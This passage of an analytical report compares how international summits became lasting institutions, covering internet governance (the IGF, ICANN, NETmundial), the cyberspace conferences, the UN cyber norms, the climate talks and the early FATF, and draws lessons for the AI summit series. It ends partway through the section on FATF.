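Computers find one another on the internet by number, and the domain name system translates a name such as un.org into its number. A master list, the root zone, contains every ending, such as .com and .fr. From 1998 a non-profit company in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), managed the system under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which also had to approve every change to the list. In theory, the United States could have deleted another country's ending and made the websites using it hard to reach. No one has shown that it ever did, but other governments disliked depending on its goodwill.

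The World Summit on the Information Society met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. It was meant mainly to help poorer countries get online, but the most bitter dispute was over American control of internet addresses. Brazil, China, Iran and others wanted governments to take joint control. The United States replied that governments would make the system slower and easier to censor. The Geneva meeting left the question open, and a UN working group then suggested four forms of oversight, along with a forum for discussion. In September 2005 the European Union also called for a larger government role, which left the United States with few allies.

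Negotiators finished the internet chapter just before the summit opened on 16 November. According to the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that organised the summit, a committee under Masood Khan of Pakistan held seven full sessions on the chapter between 13 and 15 November. The summit's final text effectively left ICANN in charge, as JURIST's *Tunis Commitment* (2005) noted.

The governments that had wanted more got two things. One was a promise of "enhanced cooperation", under which governments would deal with internet policy "on an equal footing". Nobody agreed on what this involved, and a UN working group discussed it from 2016 to 2018 without substantive result, according to the Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20 the UN Swallows the IGF* (2025), a commentary by Georgia Tech researchers who favour limiting governments' role.

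The other was the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The summit asked the UN Secretary-General to convene it for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue", according to the IGF's published mandate. Multi-stakeholder means that companies, technical experts and civil society take part alongside governments. A later paragraph barred the forum from overseeing anyone, replacing existing bodies, making binding decisions or helping to run the internet. BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's paragraph 72 and the forum that could not decide* points out that these limits were part of the original design, not an excuse for later failure. The United States probably would not have agreed to the forum without them.

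### A permanent mandate on temporary money

The IGF easily passes the continuation test. By 2025 it had held 20 annual meetings in many countries, and the General Assembly had renewed its mandate in 2010 and 2015. The Secretary-General convenes it, so the departure of one enthusiastic leader could not end it.

The IGF has had a secretariat since 2006, but UN members asked for the forum without agreeing to pay for it. The IGF's *Status of Donors' Contributions* lists about $3.8 million in donations for the first five years, $4.3 million for the next five and $11.8 million for the decade to 2025, an average of roughly $1 million a year. Finland has given the most, at $2.7 million. ICANN, whose powers caused the dispute that led to the forum, is the third-largest donor, at $1.6 million.

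In 2025 the forum spent $1.9 million, including $1.17 million on staff, according to the United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026). At that rate, Switzerland's six million francs for the next AI summit would fund the forum for over three years. The comparison slightly understates the cost of the IGF, because host governments pay most of the expenses of its annual meetings.

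BTW Media's *The IGF funding ledger and the shape of the programme* shows how the shortage of money affects the forum's work. UN officials planned a budget of about $2.8 million a year for 2017 to 2025, but the forum spent only about $0.8 million in 2020 and $1.1 million in 2023. Donors mostly pledge one year at a time, so managers keep roughly a year's costs in reserve. In 2025 the secretariat could support only four working groups between meetings, although participants wanted more. Money can limit the agenda even when donors don't interfere, because topics that already have well-funded volunteers are cheaper to support.

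The summit's twenty-year review was a chance to change this. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) made the IGF "a permanent forum of the United Nations", with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs and "appropriate staffing and resources". It also invited the Secretary-General to propose how to fund the forum sustainably. The next full review is in 2035, but the IGF's mandate no longer needs to be renewed.

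Some developing countries had wanted a separate, governments-only forum but got a dialogue among governments inside the IGF, with everyone else taking part. The United States objected to international organisations setting a standard that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet", but it did not ask for a vote, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025).

At the same session, UN officials estimated that the department that houses the IGF would need $1.27 million, including six posts, to carry out the resolution. Even if all of that went to the forum, it would cover about two-thirds of what the forum spent in 2025. Two weeks later, the UN's budget committee approved a smaller budget for the whole organisation and confirmed that 2,900 posts would be abolished, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*.

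Donors have therefore kept the IGF going since it became permanent. Germany had given almost $1.2 million for 2026 by early February. In May, ICANN's board approved a one-time gift of $1 million, on condition that the secretariat spend it only on its own operations and not on a proposed advocacy role. The condition is reasonable, but it shows why a secretariat might prefer members' dues. The forum will hold its first meeting as a permanent body in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to CircleID's *The First Casualty*.

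The IGF still places no obligations on anyone, and governments do not have to report to it on their work. The IGF itself must now report each year to a UN commission on how it is improving its work.

### The bodies that no summit created

The engineers who write the internet's technical standards have never needed a summit. Their main body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), began in 1986. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and people take part as individuals rather than as government representatives. A working group adopts a standard once it reaches "rough consensus", which means the chair has heard the objections and judged that the group can go ahead. Manufacturers follow the standards, though no law requires it, because equipment that doesn't comply can't communicate with everyone else's.

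The IETF has an advantage that most summits lack, because a company that breaks a widely used standard mainly harms itself. Its success, like that of the nuclear house gifts, is therefore weak evidence about promises that might help a rival.

ICANN has more formal power. It signs contracts with the companies that run and sell domain names, and can end a contract if a company breaks the rules. It collects more than $140 million a year, mostly in fees from those companies. It passes the tests of capacity and obligation without a treaty, but the United States government was involved in its creation. That government controlled the address system because it had paid for the early network, so it could hand the work to ICANN without asking anyone else, whereas no government has that kind of authority over AI.

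The Internet Governance Project argues that people give the world summit too much credit. It says that self-government on the internet took shape between 1996 and 2000, and that the summit began as a hostile reaction by governments. The dates support this. The project also credits private investment with at least 90 per cent of the growth in connections that the summit called for, and describes the Digital Solidarity Fund, which was meant to connect Africa, as "an abject failure". Internet use rose from just over 15 per cent of the world's population in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025, but it is hard to attribute much of that to the texts agreed in Tunis. The project accepts, however, that the summit became the place where governments, companies and civil society negotiated ICANN's future. ICANN came out of those negotiations intact, which was not certain in 2005.

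### From Dubai to the end of American control

The governments that lost the argument in Tunis tried again in December 2012, when ITU members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Several governments, including Russia's, wanted the treaty to cover the internet. The final text added articles on spam and network security, and a separate non-binding resolution gave the ITU a role in internet policy. The United States, Britain and their allies feared that governments would use these provisions to justify censorship. Eighty-nine states signed the treaty and 55 did not.

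The ITU dates from 1865 and has a treaty, hundreds of staff and almost every state as a member, but none of this helped its members agree. The countries that refused to sign lost nothing they valued, because the technical bodies kept running the internet as before. The vote count was still awkward for the United States, because most of the governments in Dubai had accepted a text it had called unacceptable, and the old arrangement therefore lacked majority support.

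Six months later Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American surveillance, including spying on President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil. The heads of ICANN, the IETF and other technical bodies publicly called for a faster end to the special American role. ICANN's chief executive then met Rousseff, who agreed to host a conference called NETmundial in São Paulo the following April.

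On 14 March 2014, about six weeks before NETmundial opened, the American government announced that it intended to give up its oversight. The conference therefore can't have caused the decision, though the approaching date may have hurried it, as the nuclear summits hurried countries with uranium to remove. The United States had also been promising since 1998 to give up this role eventually. Its main condition was that no government or group of governments could take its place.

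At NETmundial, governments, companies, technical experts and civil society queued at separate microphones and had equal time to speak. The conference agreed on a non-binding statement of principles that welcomed the American announcement and asked for an open discussion of what should follow. Russia and Cuba objected to the statement, and India withheld its endorsement. ICANN's participants took another two years to work out the detailed plan. Some Republicans in Congress tried to stop the plan and four American states sued, but the contract ended on 1 October 2016. ICANN now answers to its own participants, and governments can advise it but can't give it orders.

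The United States eventually gave up what other governments had demanded in Tunis, but those governments did not receive it. The Internet Governance Project complains that the 2025 review still does not mention the handover.

NETmundial never became an institution. Its organisers tried to turn it into a permanent initiative, but that closed in 2016. Brazil hosted a follow-up in April 2024 that produced guidelines for running multistakeholder meetings, and the General Assembly took note of them in its 2025 review. The original NETmundial probably did more than many annual conferences, as a single meeting with a decision already in view.

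### The series that began in London

The Global Conference on Cyberspace is the closest precedent for how the AI summits have developed. William Hague, Britain's foreign secretary, hosted the first one in London in November 2011 to discuss how governments and others should behave online. The series had no treaty or secretariat, and each host set the agenda and invited the guests.

| Meeting | Cyberspace conferences | Months since the last | AI summits | Months since the last |
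|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | London, November 2011 | – | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | – |
| Second | Budapest, October 2012 | 11 | Seoul, May 2024 | 6 |
| Third | Seoul, October 2013 | 12 | Paris, February 2025 | 9 |
| Fourth | The Hague, April 2015 | 18 | New Delhi, February 2026 | 12 |
| Fifth | New Delhi, November 2017 | 31 | Geneva, June 2027 (planned) | 16 |

Both series started in Britain, went to Seoul and later reached New Delhi, and in both the time between meetings kept growing. Their agendas also widened. The London internet conference had already covered economic growth and crime as well as security. The Seoul conference gave more time to helping poorer countries protect their networks, and by New Delhi the slogan was "Cyber4All", with digital inclusion and sustainable development among the themes. A wider agenda gives more countries a reason to come, but it also makes it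 harder to say what the next meeting is for.

No country hosted a sixth conference. The series continued for two meetings after Hague, its founder, left the Foreign Office in 2014, which suggests that surviving a change of leader is weak evidence that a series will last. Nobody announced the end of the series, and under the ten-year rule that Vabulas and Snidal use for inactive groups, it would not count as dead until late 2027.

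The reasons are uncertain. Governments had other places to talk by then, including UN negotiations and a growing number of regional meetings. France also started a rival effort in November 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace at the IGF's meeting in Paris. It lists nine principles, such as protecting elections from hackers, that states, companies and civil society can endorse. The United States joined in 2021, but China and Russia never did. France and New Zealand used a similar format in 2019 for the Christchurch Call on terrorist content online.

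The AI series at least has a host lined up after its fifth meeting, which the cyberspace conferences did not.

The London series did produce an institution, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which the Dutch government launched at the 2015 conference. It connects governments and companies that can offer help with countries that need it, for example to write a cybercrime law or train a team to respond to attacks. The forum began with 42 members, including states, companies and international organisations, and now has more than 200 members and partners. The Dutch foreign ministry at first paid for its secretariat in The Hague, but the forum has since become an independent foundation. It helped organise conferences on cyber training and assistance in Accra in 2023 and Geneva in 2025, so part of the London series continued with a narrower subject.

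The forum passes the tests of continuation and capacity, though it puts no obligations on its members. It seems to have lasted because its staff did work that someone wanted done every year, and because one government was willing to pay until others contributed. Countries that ask for training also have little reason to argue over the wording of a communiqué. The disputes about how states should behave, which were Hague's original subject, went to the UN.

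### Twenty-six years of talks on cyberattacks

The UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security has discussed cybersecurity since 1999, according to CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*. Russia proposed the subject and wanted a treaty, but the United States and its allies thought existing international law was enough. The UN therefore gave the work to small groups of experts from 15 to 25 governments, who could report only if they all agreed.

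In 2015, one such group produced the most important text, a list of eleven voluntary norms. Among other things, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure and should help a country whose infrastructure is under attack. The next group's talks collapsed in 2017 over how international law applies to cyberattacks. Russia then won approval for a working group open to every UN member, which for a time ran alongside another small group that the United States preferred.

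In 2025 governments agreed to turn the open working group into a permanent "Global Mechanism", which was due to meet for the first time in New York in March 2026. By then the talks had produced a website on training and a directory of officials whom governments can call when they notice a suspicious attack. CircleID calls the directory a small but useful step, and calls it unrealistic to expect a breakthrough on disarmament from the new mechanism.

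The norms have an unimpressive record on the test of effect. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on states to be guided by them. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A Russian expert had been in the group that agreed on the norms a few months before the attack.

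A single violation doesn't make a norm useless, and governments now cite the eleven norms when they accuse one another. No agreed body judges these accusations, however, and a state can usually deny responsibility. The permanent mechanism ensures that the talks will continue, but it doesn't give anyone the job of investigating an attack.

### Can a forum matter without powers?

Supporters of the IGF say it shapes decisions made elsewhere. Concettina Cassa and Anriette Esterhuysen, both long involved in the forum, call it "probouleutic", after the ancient Athenian council that prepared business for the citizens' assembly. Delegates who are not negotiating a text can admit doubts or listen to critics. CircleID's *Why the IGF Now Sits at the Fault Line* goes further and calls the forum's lack of power a safeguard, because no government or company can claim the forum has endorsed its position.

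The best evidence of the IGF's influence is that others have copied its format. The General Assembly counts more than 170 national, regional and youth versions, in a majority of UN member states, though no treaty required them. They give local regulators, companies and campaigners a regular reason to meet. That is a change in behaviour, but it does not show that any law or product turned out differently.

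Some people who know the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) well are unsure how much influence it has. *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026) summarises a discussion in which the development specialist David Souter asked how much the IGF affects major governments, the World Bank or the boards of technology companies. Another participant, Wout de Natris, said that the work between annual meetings produces documents that few people know about and that rarely influence policy. Both wanted the forum to succeed, so their doubts deserve more weight than an opponent's would.

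The case against such forums is that governments use them to avoid a decision, which fairly describes Tunis. Countries that wanted joint control of the address system got a place to discuss it, and the United States kept its contract for another eleven years. Those countries were still free to take the same demand to Dubai in 2012. Governments probably could not have reached a decision in 2005 anyway, because the United States would not have accepted joint control and no one could have forced it to.

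The forum also did not need powers of its own because other bodies were doing the technical work. The IETF wrote standards and ICANN coordinated internet addresses. The UN's cyber talks had no such body behind them, and a state that ignored the norms faced no automatic consequence. An AI summit with no powers could likewise be useful if a competent body is ready to take up its ideas, for instance on how to test a model. Without such a body, a forum can easily become a substitute for one.

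Some of the IGF's supporters want to make its influence easier to check. Jordan Carter, who works for Australia's domain name authority, proposed that the 2026 meeting take one concrete question, such as age limits for social media, set out the options and pass them directly to the bodies that will decide. The Australian government wants the forum to show its value before a UN review of digital cooperation in 2027. Others at the discussion worried that too much structure would let governments dominate. But Carter's plan would at least let people compare the forum's suggestions with what a legislature later did.

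## Why did climate conferences become permanent, and what did that change?

Governments have held UN climate talks every year since 1995, except during the pandemic in 2020, because a treaty requires them to. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which opened for signature at a summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, created a yearly conference of its members (the Conference of the Parties, or COP) and a secretariat to run it. Leaders began holding AI summits without such a treaty, and none requires them to continue. Governments have used the yearly climate conferences to rescue an agreement that failed the first time, and the talks have so far continued despite the departure of the United States. They have done less for the climate itself, since global emissions were still close to a record high in 2025.

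### From scientists' meetings to a treaty

At first, the people working on climate were almost all scientists. The first World Climate Conference, in Geneva in February 1979, drew about 350 specialists from 53 countries. It led to a research programme under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency. WMO's members also considered calling a conference of ministers but thought it premature, as Zillman recounts in *A History of Climate Activities* (2009).

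In October 1985 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, and warned that temperatures could rise more in the first half of the 21st century than they ever had in human history. They called for regular assessments of the science and, if necessary, work on a global treaty.

Franz's *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (1997) found that the science behind this warning was hardly new. Estimates of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide had barely changed since 1981. But many participants were engineers, biologists and government scientists who had not worked on climate before. They were surprised to learn that other gases, such as methane, were adding so much warming that the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide might come by 2030.

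Governments had also adopted a convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, which made a climate treaty look possible. In 1983 an American panel under Thomas Malone had doubted that the major powers would ever agree on a policy for carbon dioxide. At Villach, Malone said he had changed his mind and that it was time to start framing a convention.

In June 1988, more than 300 scientists and policymakers met in Toronto and called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The target was not binding, and emissions in 2005 were about a third higher than in 1988.

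### A scientific panel that governments control

After the Villach conference, WMO, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and an international council of scientists each chose two experts for an advisory group that was supposed to make recommendations on a treaty. Franz reports that governments distrusted the group and wanted their own scientists involved. In Washington, the Department of Energy complained that government officials had not prepared the Villach report, while the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency favoured a treaty. The agencies compromised by supporting a panel of scientists nominated by governments.

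The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Volunteer scientists write its reports, and governments then approve the summary line by line. The scientists can refuse a change that the research does not support.

This procedure is slow and tends to produce careful wording. Zillman notes that some critics have found the IPCC too cautious and others too alarmist. But a government would find it hard to dismiss findings that its own delegates have approved. The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts have written since the first AI summit, has no such approval step. The IPCC's cycle of five to seven years would be far too slow for AI.

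Governments also needed the IPCC's first report for treaty negotiations. They approved it in August 1990, and that November ministers and officials from 137 countries met in Geneva and set the terms for negotiating a treaty. Negotiators began work in February 1991 and finished the treaty on 9 May 1992, less than a month before the Rio summit. The summit gave the negotiators a deadline and 155 countries an occasion to sign. The treaty entered into force in March 1994.

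The treaty's founders made the talks hard to stop by having the conference meet every year unless its members decide otherwise. If no country offers to host, the meeting goes to Bonn, where the secretariat has its offices. When Brazil and then Chile withdrew as hosts of the 2019 conference, Spain took over with about a month's notice, helped by a secretariat that had experience running the conference. By contrast, the London series of cyberspace conferences ended when nobody hosted a sixth.

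### Kyoto and its missing members

The 1992 treaty required countries to report their emissions but set no binding limits. In Kyoto in 1997, industrialised countries agreed to binding limits that would cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries had no targets.

President Bill Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol, but it met strong opposition in the Senate, mainly because it set no emissions limits for China and India. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin.

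The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets on paper. Some bought credits for emission cuts made abroad, and several in Eastern Europe needed few new cuts because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. China's emissions more than doubled over the same period. Kyoto set binding obligations, with clear rules and regular reports, but had little effect on global emissions.

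### Copenhagen: a failure that governments later adopted

More than 100 leaders came to Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what would follow Kyoto. Their officials had not settled the main questions, so a group of about 25 countries began drafting a shorter text. President Obama finished it on the last day with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa.

The result, the Copenhagen Accord, was about three pages long. When the hosts presented it to the full conference that night, Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu, Venezuela and a few others objected. Some disliked the contents, and some were angry that a handful of governments had written it behind closed doors. The conference needed consensus to adopt anything, so it only "took note" of the accord, acknowledging the text without approving it. Most commentators called the summit a failure.

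A year later in Cancún, Mexico, governments formally adopted most of the same ideas, and in 2015 they built the Paris Agreement on them.

| Subject | Copenhagen, 2009 | Cancún, 2010 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on warming | Below 2°C, with 1.5°C to be considered later | The same, formally adopted | Well below 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C |
| National pledges | Countries list their own | UN documents record the pledges | Every member submits a new one every five years |
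| Checking | More reporting, with outside scrutiny of developing countries | Procedures for both | One reporting system for all, with some flexibility for poorer countries |
| Money for poorer countries | $100 billion a year by 2020 | The same, plus a Green Climate Fund | The same sum each year until 2025 |

By the Cancún conference, about 140 countries had endorsed the Copenhagen accord, and the Mexican hosts had consulted far more widely than the Danes had. Only Bolivia still objected at the end, and the chair ruled that one country could not veto everyone else.

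Because the conference was held every year, the next meeting was already on the calendar and governments could try again with the accord. The accord probably also survived because it reflected what the United States and China were each willing to accept, as any later deal would have had to. Its content came from a bargain among a few large emitters.

### Pledges with common reporting

Under the Paris Agreement, each government decides what to promise. It must submit a new pledge every five years, which should go further than the last, and report on its progress every two years under common rules. The duty to submit and report is legally binding, but the targets are not. The nuclear security summits also let each government choose its own pledge, or "house gift", but governments there refused a common reporting form.

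This design brought in China, India and, for a time, the United States. Michael Gerrard, a law professor at Columbia University, told Carbon Brief that Obama joined without a Senate vote by arguing that Paris placed no binding legal obligations on the country. A later president could therefore leave just as easily.

Most governments do submit pledges, though often late. By August 2026 the UN had received 154 in the latest round, covering 71 per cent of global emissions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Governments face no penalty for failing to report. The United States faced no consequences when it failed to submit its emissions data in 2025, while it was still a member of both treaties.

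### Has the treaty reduced warming?

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition projects 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their long-term net-zero targets. The outlook has improved by 0.2 to 0.9°C, depending on which Paris-era estimate is used and whether the comparison is with current policies or pledges.

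Emissions have also grown more slowly, by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016 compared with 1.7 per cent between 1990 and 2015, but they are still far above what the Paris goals require. Warming will now exceed 1.5°C. Emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 for even a 50 per cent chance of bringing warming back to that level by 2100. Current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

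It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the treaty. UNEP said in 2025 that the Paris Agreement had played a key role in lowering the projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). But UNEP helped create the climate talks, so it is not a neutral judge. Its 2026 report also points to solar and wind power, which have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s, mainly because of German subsidies and huge factories in China, both of which were under way well before the Paris Agreement.

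Cheap technology and the treaty are not entirely separate explanations, because some governments subsidised solar power partly to meet their Kyoto targets, and a long-term agreement may have persuaded investors that demand would last. An analyst who subtracted everything that cheaper technology achieved would also subtract some of the treaty's own effect. Comparing members with non-members also reveals little about the treaty's effect, because almost every country joined.

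The same election changed both the United States' membership and its energy policy, so the American withdrawal is not a natural experiment of the effect of membership.

Some of the pledges were also weak. Climate scientist Rogelj (2026) notes that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than their current trends. Weak targets inflate the G7's compliance scores in the same way. NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* suggests that much of the improvement came in the first years after Paris. The treaty probably contributed to that improvement, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

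### Why the ozone treaty did better

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, has a much clearer record. Its members have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

Negotiators kept the Montreal Protocol narrow. Its first version covered eight chemicals, used mainly in refrigerators, aerosols, foams and fire extinguishers. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits.

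Members also agreed not to trade these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, so it had a reason to join even if it cared little about ozone. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund to cover the cost of switching. The climate treaty began with much vaguer promises of help and no comparable trade rule.

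Regular revision may have mattered most. The 1987 Montreal Protocol would only have halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of chemicals it controlled, which was not enough to save the ozone layer. Members agreed in 1990 to end production in rich countries by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996. They can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the change then binds every member without further ratification. Climate negotiators have never agreed on a voting rule, so they need consensus for almost everything.

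The founders of the climate talks had the ozone treaty in mind, and Franz reports that UNEP wanted to repeat its success as a broker. But carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, steelworks and almost every other part of the economy, and for years the alternatives cost much more. Trade measures are also more contentious when they affect whole industries. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, and many developing countries complained about this at the 2026 conference. Advanced AI chips are more like CFCs than carbon dioxide in that very few companies can make them, but most governments want more chips, whereas they wanted to get rid of CFCs.

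### A small group or everyone?

The political scientist David Victor argued in his 2011 book *Global Warming Gridlock* that the UN talks had too many participants and were negotiating about the wrong thing. Almost 200 governments must agree before anything happens, but most emissions come from a few large economies. The G20's members, excluding the African Union, produce 76 per cent of global emissions, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's summary.

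Victor also thought it was a mistake to negotiate over national emission totals. Governments do not fully control these, so a cautious government will promise only what it expects to happen anyway. He wanted a few willing countries to begin by trading promises about policies, with each promise depending on what the others did. They would reserve some of the benefits for members, to give other countries a reason to join. World trade rules grew in this way, from an agreement among 23 countries in 1947 to an organisation with over 160 members.

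Defenders of the UN talks reply that a club of large emitters would leave out the people with the most to lose. The Marshall Islands produces almost no emissions but could lose much of its land to the sea. Small island states pushed hard for the 1.5°C goal, which the largest emitters would probably not have adopted on their own. A small group also has trouble getting others to accept its decisions, as the objections in Copenhagen showed.

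Neither side can cite a clear success on climate. The Major Economies Forum, which Obama founded in 2009 with 17 large economies as members, never produced a major agreement of its own. Reducing the number of countries does not help much if China and the United States still disagree. Hoffman and colleagues' review found that treaties among fewer countries tended to do better, but those treaties may also have dealt with easier subjects.

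The history of the Copenhagen Accord suggests that governments need both small groups and the full conference. A few governments could write a deal that the full conference could not, but it had no formal standing until nearly every government had agreed to it. Victor's best point may be the one about promising policies, since a government can do that in a group of any size.

### The talks without the United States

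President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The exit took effect in November 2020, and President Joe Biden rejoined three months later. Trump withdrew again, effective 27 January 2026. He has also given notice that the country will leave the 1992 treaty itself, which no other country has done. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The Senate approved the 1992 treaty unanimously, and lawyers disagree about whether a president can withdraw from it unilaterally.

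No other government has followed the United States, as André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who led the 2025 conference, pointed out in Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). The United States sent no delegation to that conference, COP30 in Belém, but the remaining governments still reached an agreement. It included a promise to triple funding by 2035 to help poorer countries adapt to climate change.

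Money has been a bigger problem than membership. The United States normally paid about 22 per cent of the secretariat's core budget. Michael Bloomberg and other donors have promised to cover the gap, which keeps the staff employed but makes a treaty body partly dependent on philanthropy. The IPCC is more exposed because it relies entirely on voluntary contributions, and about 30 per cent of all the money it has received came from the United States. Other countries gave more when Trump stopped paying in 2017, but in October 2025 the panel warned of an "accelerating decline" in contributions. American scientists are still taking part, and universities and charities are helping to pay for their travel.

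Turkey and Australia jointly held the next conference, COP31, in Antalya in November 2026, and it went badly. It ran two days over and became the longest in the history of the talks, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The hosts proposed a general political statement, the "Antalya Pact", that did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Britain, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to accept it, so the conference ended without a general political statement.

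Accounts differ on who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, say in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its faults. But the European Union was not alone in blocking decisions. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a separate one on cutting emissions, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi think-tank, in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

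Routine work continued without the pact. According to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*, governments adopted 46 decisions, including one that settled a long dispute over which treaty should govern an adaptation fund. About 80 countries also signed a voluntary pledge to get 35 per cent of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035. A G7 meeting that failed to agree on its main text would have produced much less. But many of the 46 decisions were procedural, and governments could not agree on a starting figure for the money they had promised in Belém to triple, so nobody can say how much they owe.

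Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator, had warned in January that the talks might become harder without the United States, which often brokered compromises. The Antalya conference fits that warning, but the Belém conference does not. The Trump administration would also have been very unlikely to help broker a text on moving away from fossil fuels.

The American exit has harmed the treaty's effect more than its survival. UNEP's 2026 projection of warming under current pledges was worse than the previous year's, partly because it no longer counts the American pledge. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). This fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that organisations usually outlive the departure of a powerful member, but it also shows that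 a treaty can survive and still achieve little when that member is the world's second-largest emitter.

After Antalya, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said there was "scope to improve, modernise and reform" the talks. Governments had discussed how the conference makes decisions but failed to agree, so the subject automatically goes onto the agenda for 2027.

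## How did some expert networks gain the power to set rules?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty and only about 40 members, yet most of the world's governments have changed their laws to meet its standards. It is the strongest case of a communiqué that produced a lasting institution. Much of its power comes from banks, because governments expect them to avoid countries that FATF lists as failing to meet those standards. The climate talks have a treaty and almost every country as a member, but they can't penalise a government that ignores them. Like FATF, bank supervisors and biologists have written rules that others followed without a treaty. The experts' agreement was seldom enough, and someone with money or legal authority also had to penalise those who ignored the rules.

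### From a communiqué to a permanent body

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look legitimate. The United States made it a crime in the 1980s. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Julia Morse, a political scientist who has written a book on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), said that criminals could still move their money abroad and that American banks worried about losing business to less strict countries. A UN convention of December 1988 already required its members to outlaw the laundering of drug money, but nobody inspected them.

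At their Paris summit in July 1989, G7 leaders set up a task force to study how criminals laundered money, review what governments were doing about it and recommend further measures. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the summit participants invited eight other countries with relevant experience, including Switzerland and Luxembourg. The task force had a one-year mandate.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) issued 40 recommendations in 1990. It asked governments, for example, to make money laundering a crime and to require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In 1991 FATF began checking whether its members were complying. Members first assessed themselves, and later sent experts to inspect one another in what FATF calls mutual evaluations.

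Money could still flow to countries outside the group, so FATF responded with regional bodies, now nine of them, whose members promise to follow the recommendations and accept evaluations. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, points out that these bodies extended the standards to more than 200 economies without changing who controlled FATF.

For its first eleven years, FATF relied on peer pressure. According to *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021), it began publishing a blacklist of uncooperative countries in 2000, suspended it after criticism from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and replaced it in 2007. The present system dates from 2010. Evaluators visit each country roughly once a decade and rate its laws and how well they work. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve.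 If it makes too little progress, FATF puts it on a public "grey list" with an action plan, and inspectors visit again before it can come off.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories in June 2026. FATF removed four of them, including Bulgaria and Monaco, on 30 October and added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). A separate blacklist contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

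The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) operated under temporary mandates for thirty years. In April 2019, ministers gave it an open-ended mandate and agreed on a new way to fund it, according to FATF (2019). By 2022 it had a staff of 65 in Paris. Its founders had asked for little more than a report, but it passes the tests of continuation, capacity and obligation.

### Why banks pay attention

FATF cannot fine anyone, but national laws require banks to identify their customers and examine risky ones more closely, and regulators punish banks that don't. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. The laws rarely specify which customers are risky, so a credible list of high-risk countries is useful to a bank's compliance staff.

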